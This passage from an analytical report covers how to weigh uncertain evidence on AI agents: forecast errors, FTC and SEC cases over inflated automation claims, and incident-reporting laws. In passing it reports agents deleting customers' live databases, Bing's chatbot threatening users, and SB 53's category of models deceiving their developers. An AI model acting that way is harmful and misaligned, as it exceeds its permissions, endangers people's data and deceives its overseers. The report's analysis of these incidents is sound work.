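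Sources can also overlap in part. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* describes trials that compare two treatments with one shared control group. If a trial compared two agents with the same group of programmers working by hand, and that group happened to be unusually slow, both agents would look too good. Where n equally precise sources have errors with a correlation of r, together they are worth only:

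n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent sources

If the errors of five sources have a correlation of 0.5, the sources together provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones, and adding more never brings the total above 2. Forecasters rarely know the correlation, but they can ask who collected the data, who took part and which method the researchers used. Five surveys that all ask workers how long a task would have taken without AI probably share much of their error, even if five different organizations ran them.

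### How results age

A sound trial of last year's agents can still give the wrong estimate for this year's. As the trial ages, its expected bias usually becomes more negative because newer agents are better, and τ grows because nobody knows how much better they are at the work in question.

In the invented example, the trial was a year old and had a τ of 0.20. If all of that came from its age, and τ keeps growing by 0.20 a year, its weight falls quickly:

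| Age of the trial | τ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| New | 0 | 278 |
| Six months | 0.10 | 74 |
| One year | 0.20 | 23 |
| Two years | 0.40 | 6 |

The trial loses 92% of its weight in the first year. More participants would not have helped much, since even an infinitely large trial would have a weight of only 25 after a year. Two smaller trials a year apart would therefore often be more useful to a forecaster than a single large trial. If the trial in the example were two years old and its expected bias had doubled to −0.20, the combined estimate would be 1.19, with a range from 0.89 to 1.58.

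The growth rate of τ is uncertain. Between METR's first trial and its later estimate for returning developers, the effect of AI on the rate of work rose by 0.37 on a log scale in less than a year, though METR considers the later estimate unreliable. A participant in the first trial, who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, could believe that AI had slowed him down in February 2025 but found it "much much harder to believe" a few months later, with newer models. The trial showed that such impressions can be wrong, so his remark is only weak additional evidence.

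*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* found no such rise. Its average barely changed as studies from 2022 to 2025 were added, although the models improved enormously. The paper suggests that the models' raw ability may not be the main source of productivity gains. The stable average is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a running average responds slowly. If ten early studies average 0.30 and the next five average 0.45, the running average rises only to 0.35. The later studies may also have covered harder settings. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that uplift rises in step with benchmark scores, and it supports a modest bias correction for age and a generous τ.

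Low estimates of what agents can do have become outdated fastest. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that agents failed at 97% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. HRD's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* said that the success rate had "barely moved" by mid-2026 and was still below 5%. The success rate had risen to 41.3% by November.

### What experts predicted about METR's trial

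Forecasters often use expert opinion as their prior. METR's 2025 trial is a rare test of such opinion, because Becker and colleagues asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result before anyone knew it. The economists were mostly academics and doctoral students from leading universities, and the specialists came from universities and leading AI companies.

The economists predicted that developers would need 39% less time with AI, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38% less. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, so the forecasts were off by 58 and 57 percentage points.

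| Group | Predicted change in time | Predicted rate of work | Miss in percentage points | Miss in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 39% shorter | 1.64 | 58 | 0.67 |
| Machine-learning specialists | 38% shorter | 1.61 | 57 | 0.65 |
| The developers themselves | 24% shorter | 1.32 | 43 | 0.45 |
| *Measured result* | *19% longer* | *0.84* | | |

Both expert groups predicted that work would go almost twice as fast as it did in the trial. Chance explains only part of the error. Even if the true slowdown was 2%, the bottom of the interval, the economists were off by 41 percentage points.

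The experts had good information, because METR described the design, the projects, how the developers were recruited and how Cursor works. It also gave them a preliminary figure of 25% for the share of developers who had used Cursor before, when the true figure was 44%. If this error affected the forecasts, it should have made them more cautious. METR offered most experts up to $50 for accuracy, but a guess of 1.64 still earned about $18, so they had little money at stake.

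The experts may have erred because they relied on earlier experiments with artificial tasks. Two well-known ones found time reductions of 56% and 21%, which average 38.5%, close to the experts' forecast. METR did not publish the experts' reasoning, so the match may be a coincidence. But anyone who averaged the two results without correcting for the setting would have made almost the same error.

The developers' forecasts were wrong on average, but the developers predicted fairly well where AI would help more and where it would help less. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on tasks where the developers expected AI to save at least a third of their time, and the slowdown grew steadily as the expected saving shrank. A forecaster can keep this information by subtracting the bias from the developers' estimates instead of discarding them.

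Experts sometimes expect too little of AI. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) took part in a forecasting tournament. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3%, and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

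Shorter-term forecasts of benchmark scores have been more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median prediction for 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, forecasters as a group were about right on benchmarks for 2025 but underestimated AI companies' revenue growth.

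These cases suggest the direction of the bias depends on the question. Experts expected too little of AI on mathematics tests and too much of it in the daily work of experienced programmers. The second finding comes from a single trial, so it is a better reason to put a wide spread around expert opinion than to apply a fixed correction. A spread of 0.30, as in the invented example, would have been too narrow here because both expert groups missed by more than twice that. Forecasters can also record dated predictions of uplift and compare them with later trials, which would gradually replace guesses about their own bias with measurements.

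### Which way past claims erred

The table sorts claims that people later reversed, corrected or overtook by the direction of the original error.

| Direction | Original claim | Later evidence | Was it wrong when made? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too favourable to AI | Klarna's assistant matched human service | The chief executive spoke of "lower quality", though Klarna later repeated the claim | Disputed |
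| Too favourable | Cursor's agents built a browser "from scratch" | Outside libraries did some of the core work | Yes |
| Too favourable | An AI tool led to 44% more new materials | MIT disowned the paper | Nobody can verify it |
| Too favourable | All 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts were sound enough to release | OpenAI withdrew three the next day | Yes, for those three |
| Too favourable | Code that passes SWE-bench's tests is good enough to use | Maintainers would have rejected about half of it | Yes, for the models studied |
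| Too favourable | AI would save METR's developers 24% to 39% of their time | Tasks took 19% longer | Yes |
| Too unfavourable | Agents had permanently destroyed data at Replit and Railway | Both customers got their data back | Yes |
| Too unfavourable | Cursor's browser had apparently never been buildable | Others built a corrected version within days | Unproven, from too small a sample |
| Too unfavourable | Klarna had gone back to hiring people | It had two new freelancers | Greatly overstated |
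| Too unfavourable | AI was not yet doubling the pace of Anthropic's research | METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration | Defensible but misleading |
| Too unfavourable | AI had a 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | It reached that level in July 2025 | A poor forecast |
| Too unfavourable | Agents can complete only 2.5% of freelance projects | The best agent reached 41.3% | No, overtaken |
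| Too unfavourable | AI slows experienced developers down | A later trial weakly suggests a time saving | No, probably overtaken |

The table cannot show whether optimists or sceptics are wrong more often, because it contains only prominent cases that somebody later checked. It omits Amazon's Kiro outage because neither side has withdrawn its account, and Microsoft's estimate of 24% more pull requests because no other team has yet tested it with the company's data.

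The two claims that were accurate when made but later went out of date both came to understate what agents accomplish, as expected while agents are improving. A forecaster who finds a discouraging result should therefore check the date and the model first. For an encouraging result, it is more urgent to check what the researchers counted and whether anyone else has seen the data.

Early reports of damage, like those from Replit's and Railway's customers, need a different correction. A forecaster estimating the damage from such failures could wait a few days for the follow-up, or expect the first figure to be too high and give it a large τ.

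## How policymakers can use uncertain evidence

A minister or head of purchasing has to decide whether to act even when the evidence is uncertain, and either choice can turn out to be a mistake. How much proof to ask for depends on how much harm each mistake would do, so the same evidence can be more than enough for one decision and far too weak for another.

### When one incident is enough

Suppose a safeguard costs C and would prevent a loss of L. Officials can waste C on a danger that never materializes, or suffer L because they did nothing. If p is the probability of the loss without the safeguard, the safeguard is worth having when:

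p > C / L

A government department could require a person to confirm every deletion that an agent proposes in a live database. If this takes £10,000 of staff time a year and a lost database would cost £1 million, the rule is worthwhile once the yearly risk of losing the database exceeds 1%. Banning agents would prevent the same loss, but if the department gave up £800,000 of useful work a year, the ban would be worthwhile only if the risk exceeded 80%.

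The PocketOS deletion is good enough evidence for the first rule, though no single incident could justify the ban. It gives no failure rate, but the customer and the supplier agree on what the agent sent. A department that also keeps powerful tokens where its agents can read them would struggle to argue that its own risk is below 1%.

A national productivity forecast needs much more evidence, because it multiplies several uncertain quantities. Suppose 10% of workers use agents, agents help with a quarter of their work, and output on that work rises by 20%. National output then rises by about 0.5%. If each of the three numbers could be half or double the estimate, the rise could be anywhere from 0.06% to 4%. In an economy that produces £3 trillion a year and pays 40% of it in tax, the extra revenue would be between £0.75 billion and £48 billion a year. The three estimates are unlikely to all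 be too high or all be too low, but a finance ministry that planned its spending around the 0.5% figure could still be badly wrong. It would also need to know whether time saved becomes extra output, which the British evaluations of Copilot could not establish.

### Evidence before the claim

American advertising law already requires more proof when a false claim would do more harm. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the ban on deceptive advertising, and its policy statement (FTC, 1984) requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it. What counts as reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts would expect. An advertiser who mentions a particular kind of support must have it. A company that says "studies show" its agent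 works therefore needs studies, but it may need less evidence for a claim that doesn't mention any.

The timing of the evidence matters as much as the amount. An advertiser who makes a claim without evidence has broken the law even if the claim later proves true, although the FTC may decide that the case isn't worth bringing. Like preregistration, this rule makes it harder to announce a result first and look for support afterwards.

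In August 2025, the FTC sued Air AI, a company that sold "conversational AI" for phone calls together with business coaching. *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its agent could "do the entire job of a full time agent" with no training or management. According to the FTC, the agent often could not place a call, book an appointment or take down an email address, and customers had to write an answer in advance for every question a caller might ask. One customer spent months preparing a test agent for a building company. The agent read aloud parts of its script that callers were not meant to hear, hung up on people, and invented answers.

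Most of the charges concern promised earnings and refunds rather than what the agent could do. The FTC says customers lost about $19 million in total, but it gives different figures for the largest individual losses, up to $100,000 in the complaint and $250,000 in its announcement of the same case (FTC, 2025).

Air AI settled, so no court tested these allegations at trial. The proposed order would suspend most of an $18 million judgment because the operators cannot pay it. They would pay $50,000, less than 0.3% of what customers reportedly lost. The order would also ban them from selling business opportunities and from making earnings claims without adequate evidence. The ban might deter other sellers, but the payment alone would hardly do so.

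### Two disputed automation rates

Companies also make claims to investors, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates. Presto Automation sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In January 2023 the company told investors that the system's "non-intervention" rate was consistently above 95%, and an analyst who followed Presto understood this to mean no human was involved.

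According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), Presto counted only interventions by restaurant staff. In the original version of its own technology, software transcribed speech and workers in places such as the Philippines and India entered every order. A more advanced version, piloted from June 2023, still needed these workers for about 70% of orders. Presto also published rates of 95% to 99% for units that ran on another company's technology, without verifying the supplier's data. One of its executives objected internally that the "AI is doing NONE of the work".

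Presto corrected its statements only after it learned of the investigation. In October 2023 it disclosed that off-site workers entered and checked orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed human help, which was easy to misread because the figure covered only the few pilot restaurants. A month later it explained this and said that at most of its other restaurants, all orders did. It also disclosed that the non-intervention rate averaged 85%, even by its own narrow definition.

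The other case concerns Nate, a shopping app that was supposed to complete purchases on any retail website. The SEC's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that its founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by misleading investors about the app. In February 2020, an investor's employee asked how often a human had to step in. Saniger replied that success rates ranged from 93% to 97% and exceeded 99% on the most important sites. The SEC alleges that contract workers were completing virtually every order by hand.

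| Claim | What the company or founder told investors | What officials say happened | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto's own technology, January 2023 | Above 95% "non-intervention" | Humans entered every order; in the later pilot, about 70% | SEC findings, which Presto neither admitted nor denied |
| Nate, February 2020 | 93% to 97% success, or above 99% on the main sites | Virtually no orders automated | Allegation, which Saniger denies |
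| Nate, spring 2021 | Neural networks that bought things as consumers do | An employee put the automation rate at "essentially zero" | Allegation, which Saniger denies |

The Nate investor had made a successful purchase through the app before investing. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors whose orders they should complete quickly. A customer who receives a pair of shoes can't tell from them whether a person or software filled in the checkout form. Internal records could have shown which it was. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate had a dashboard of automation rates and that Saniger restricted access to it.

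These official documents deserve different weights. The SEC's order against Presto contains findings, but Presto agreed to them only as part of a settlement. Saniger has pleaded not guilty to criminal charges, and his case was still at an early stage in June 2026. *The First Real Test* (2026), published that month by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described it as the first of its kind heading for trial. A guilty plea is usually stronger evidence because the defendant is admitting something against their own interest, though they may do so to get a lighter sentence. Quinn Emanuel cites the guilty plea of the former chief executive of Kubient, a company whose AI software was supposed to detect fake advertising views.

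The standard of proof also varies with the penalty. The SEC needed to show only that Presto had been negligent, and it imposed no fine after considering the company's finances. Saniger faces up to 20 years in prison on each of two counts, and prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt.

All of this takes years. Prosecutors charged Saniger five years after the email about 93% to 97%, and by then Nate no longer existed. Anyone choosing a product today has to ask directly in what share of cases no person anywhere did any of the work.

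### Who has to report an incident

Securities law can punish a company for a misleading statement, but a company whose agent fails can often stay silent. Reporting laws are meant to change that. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the European Union had enacted a duty to report AI incidents. California enacted such a duty that September in SB 53. The table lists the duties as enacted.

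| | EU AI Act: high-risk systems | EU AI Act: the most powerful general models | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Companies that provide AI for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations |
| What | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | Serious incidents and possible remedies | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe |
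| To whom | National authorities | The EU's AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| When | Within 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | Within 15 days; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| Start date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 | 1 January 2026 |

The dates when AI rules take effect may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Companies should check which rules are in force to know their duties.

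The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems set a sensible standard of proof. A company must report an incident once it has established that its system caused the harm, or that there is a reasonable likelihood it did. It may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. Early accounts of the deletions at Replit and Railway overstated the damage, so a register that accepts early reports needs a way to correct them.

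Both laws target severe harm, and most of the failures that businesses worry about would fall outside them. The PocketOS deletion injured nobody, and writing code for a car rental firm is not a listed high-risk use, so probably neither law would have required a report. Neither law requires companies to report how many runs succeeded. Regulators could ask for that number along with each report, and suppliers that charge by usage should already have something close to it. Outsiders will see little of what California collects because the reports are exempt from its public records law, though the state is due to publish an anonymized annual summary from 2027.

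### What waiting is worth

A buyer can often get better evidence by running a trial, but the trial costs money and postpones any benefit. Suppose a public agency is considering a tool that will bring either a £3 million gain or a £2 million loss, with equal probability. All the numbers in this example are invented. Buying now is worth:

0.5 × £3m − 0.5 × £2m = £0.5m

For £0.2 million, the agency could instead run a trial that shows for certain which outcome it would get. It would then buy the tool only if the trial succeeded:

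0.5 × £3m + 0.5 × £0 − £0.2m = £1.3m

The trial is worth so much because it lets the agency avoid the £2 million loss. But if waiting halves the gain to £1.5 million, the trial's value falls to £0.55 million, barely more than the value of buying at once. The trial stops being worthwhile if the delay reduces the gain by more than about 53%.

Few trials are decisive. If a trial gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the tool is good or bad, an agency that follows its result will sometimes reject a good tool or buy a bad one.

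| Option | Average result if the tool is good | Average result if it is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy now | +£3.0m | −£2.0m | £0.5m |
| Decisive trial, no cost of delay | +£2.8m | −£0.2m | £1.3m |
| Decisive trial, delay halves the gain | +£1.3m | −£0.2m | £0.55m |
| 80% accurate trial, no cost of delay | +£2.2m | −£0.6m | £0.8m |
| 80% accurate trial, delay halves the gain | +£1.0m | −£0.6m | £0.2m |
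| Buy now, with a right to cancel that limits the loss to £0.5m | +£3.0m | −£0.5m | £1.25m |

Running the 80% accurate trial first is better than buying now if waiting costs nothing, but worse if waiting halves the gain. An agency that insists on a trial however long it takes can therefore lose money by waiting.

A right to cancel is almost as useful as a separate, decisive trial, and it causes no delay. When a decision is easy to reverse, the buyer needs less proof beforehand. But the agency has to notice if the tool is failing, and the evidence on workers' own estimates suggests that it might not if it relies on asking staff. Before signing, it should decide what to measure. It should also record the same measure for some teams without the tool, and get a contractual right to supplier logs that show how often people did the work behind the scenes.

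Whether a trial is worth its cost also depends on how likely a gain seems beforehand. If the trial is decisive and delay has no cost, the trial is worth its cost only when the chance of a gain is between about 7% and 90%. Below that range the agency should not buy, and above it the trial would rarely change the decision. With agents, the result may also be out of date by the time the trial ends.

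### The dispute over waiting

Governments face the same choice when they regulate AI, but the stakes are larger and there are no agreed probabilities. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 colleagues called for "evidence-based" AI policy. They wanted risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", as quoted by Casper and colleagues. They also called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. Amazon made a marginal-risk argument when it defended Kiro by saying that an engineer could have made the same mistake.

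The case for this position is strongest when a rule has large downsides and is hard to undo. A ban on agents in public services would give up whatever they could contribute. Lawmakers who acted on the 2.5% success rate from the Remote Labor Index would have relied on a number that soon went out of date, and those who acted on a company's claim to have replaced 700 workers would have relied on one that many people misread.

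Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed, so policymakers who wait for more of it will not treat all risks equally. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it. Some harms are also hard to measure, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28% per flight.

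Casper and colleagues also warn that industries have used demands for proof to delay regulation. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company do this, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". This history shows that people can misuse the argument, but it doesn't show that everyone who makes it is stalling. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 authors had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers should have known about those ties, which are a good reason to check the authors' factual claims but don't make the reasoning wrong.

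Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Process rules might require developers to document risks, submit to outside assessment or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the evidence. They list 15 process rules, including protection for whistleblowers.

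The two sides of the debate over acting on uncertain evidence are now close. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed up that work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts predictions grounded in technical methods and historical experience as evidence, so governments need not wait for a harm to occur. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill partly because it addressed dangers that nobody had yet observed. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that consists mostly of procedural rules.

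The burden of process rules remains in dispute. Casper and colleagues call the downside of one such rule, a requirement to register large models, "practically negligible" because the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a form that a large developer fills in once, but less obvious for all 15 rules together, and the paper does not measure the burden.

Critics also fear that reporting duties will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that if the reports persuade lawmakers to act, evidence-based policy has worked as intended. This answer is good only if the reports give a fair picture, which incident counts can't do without the total number of agent runs.
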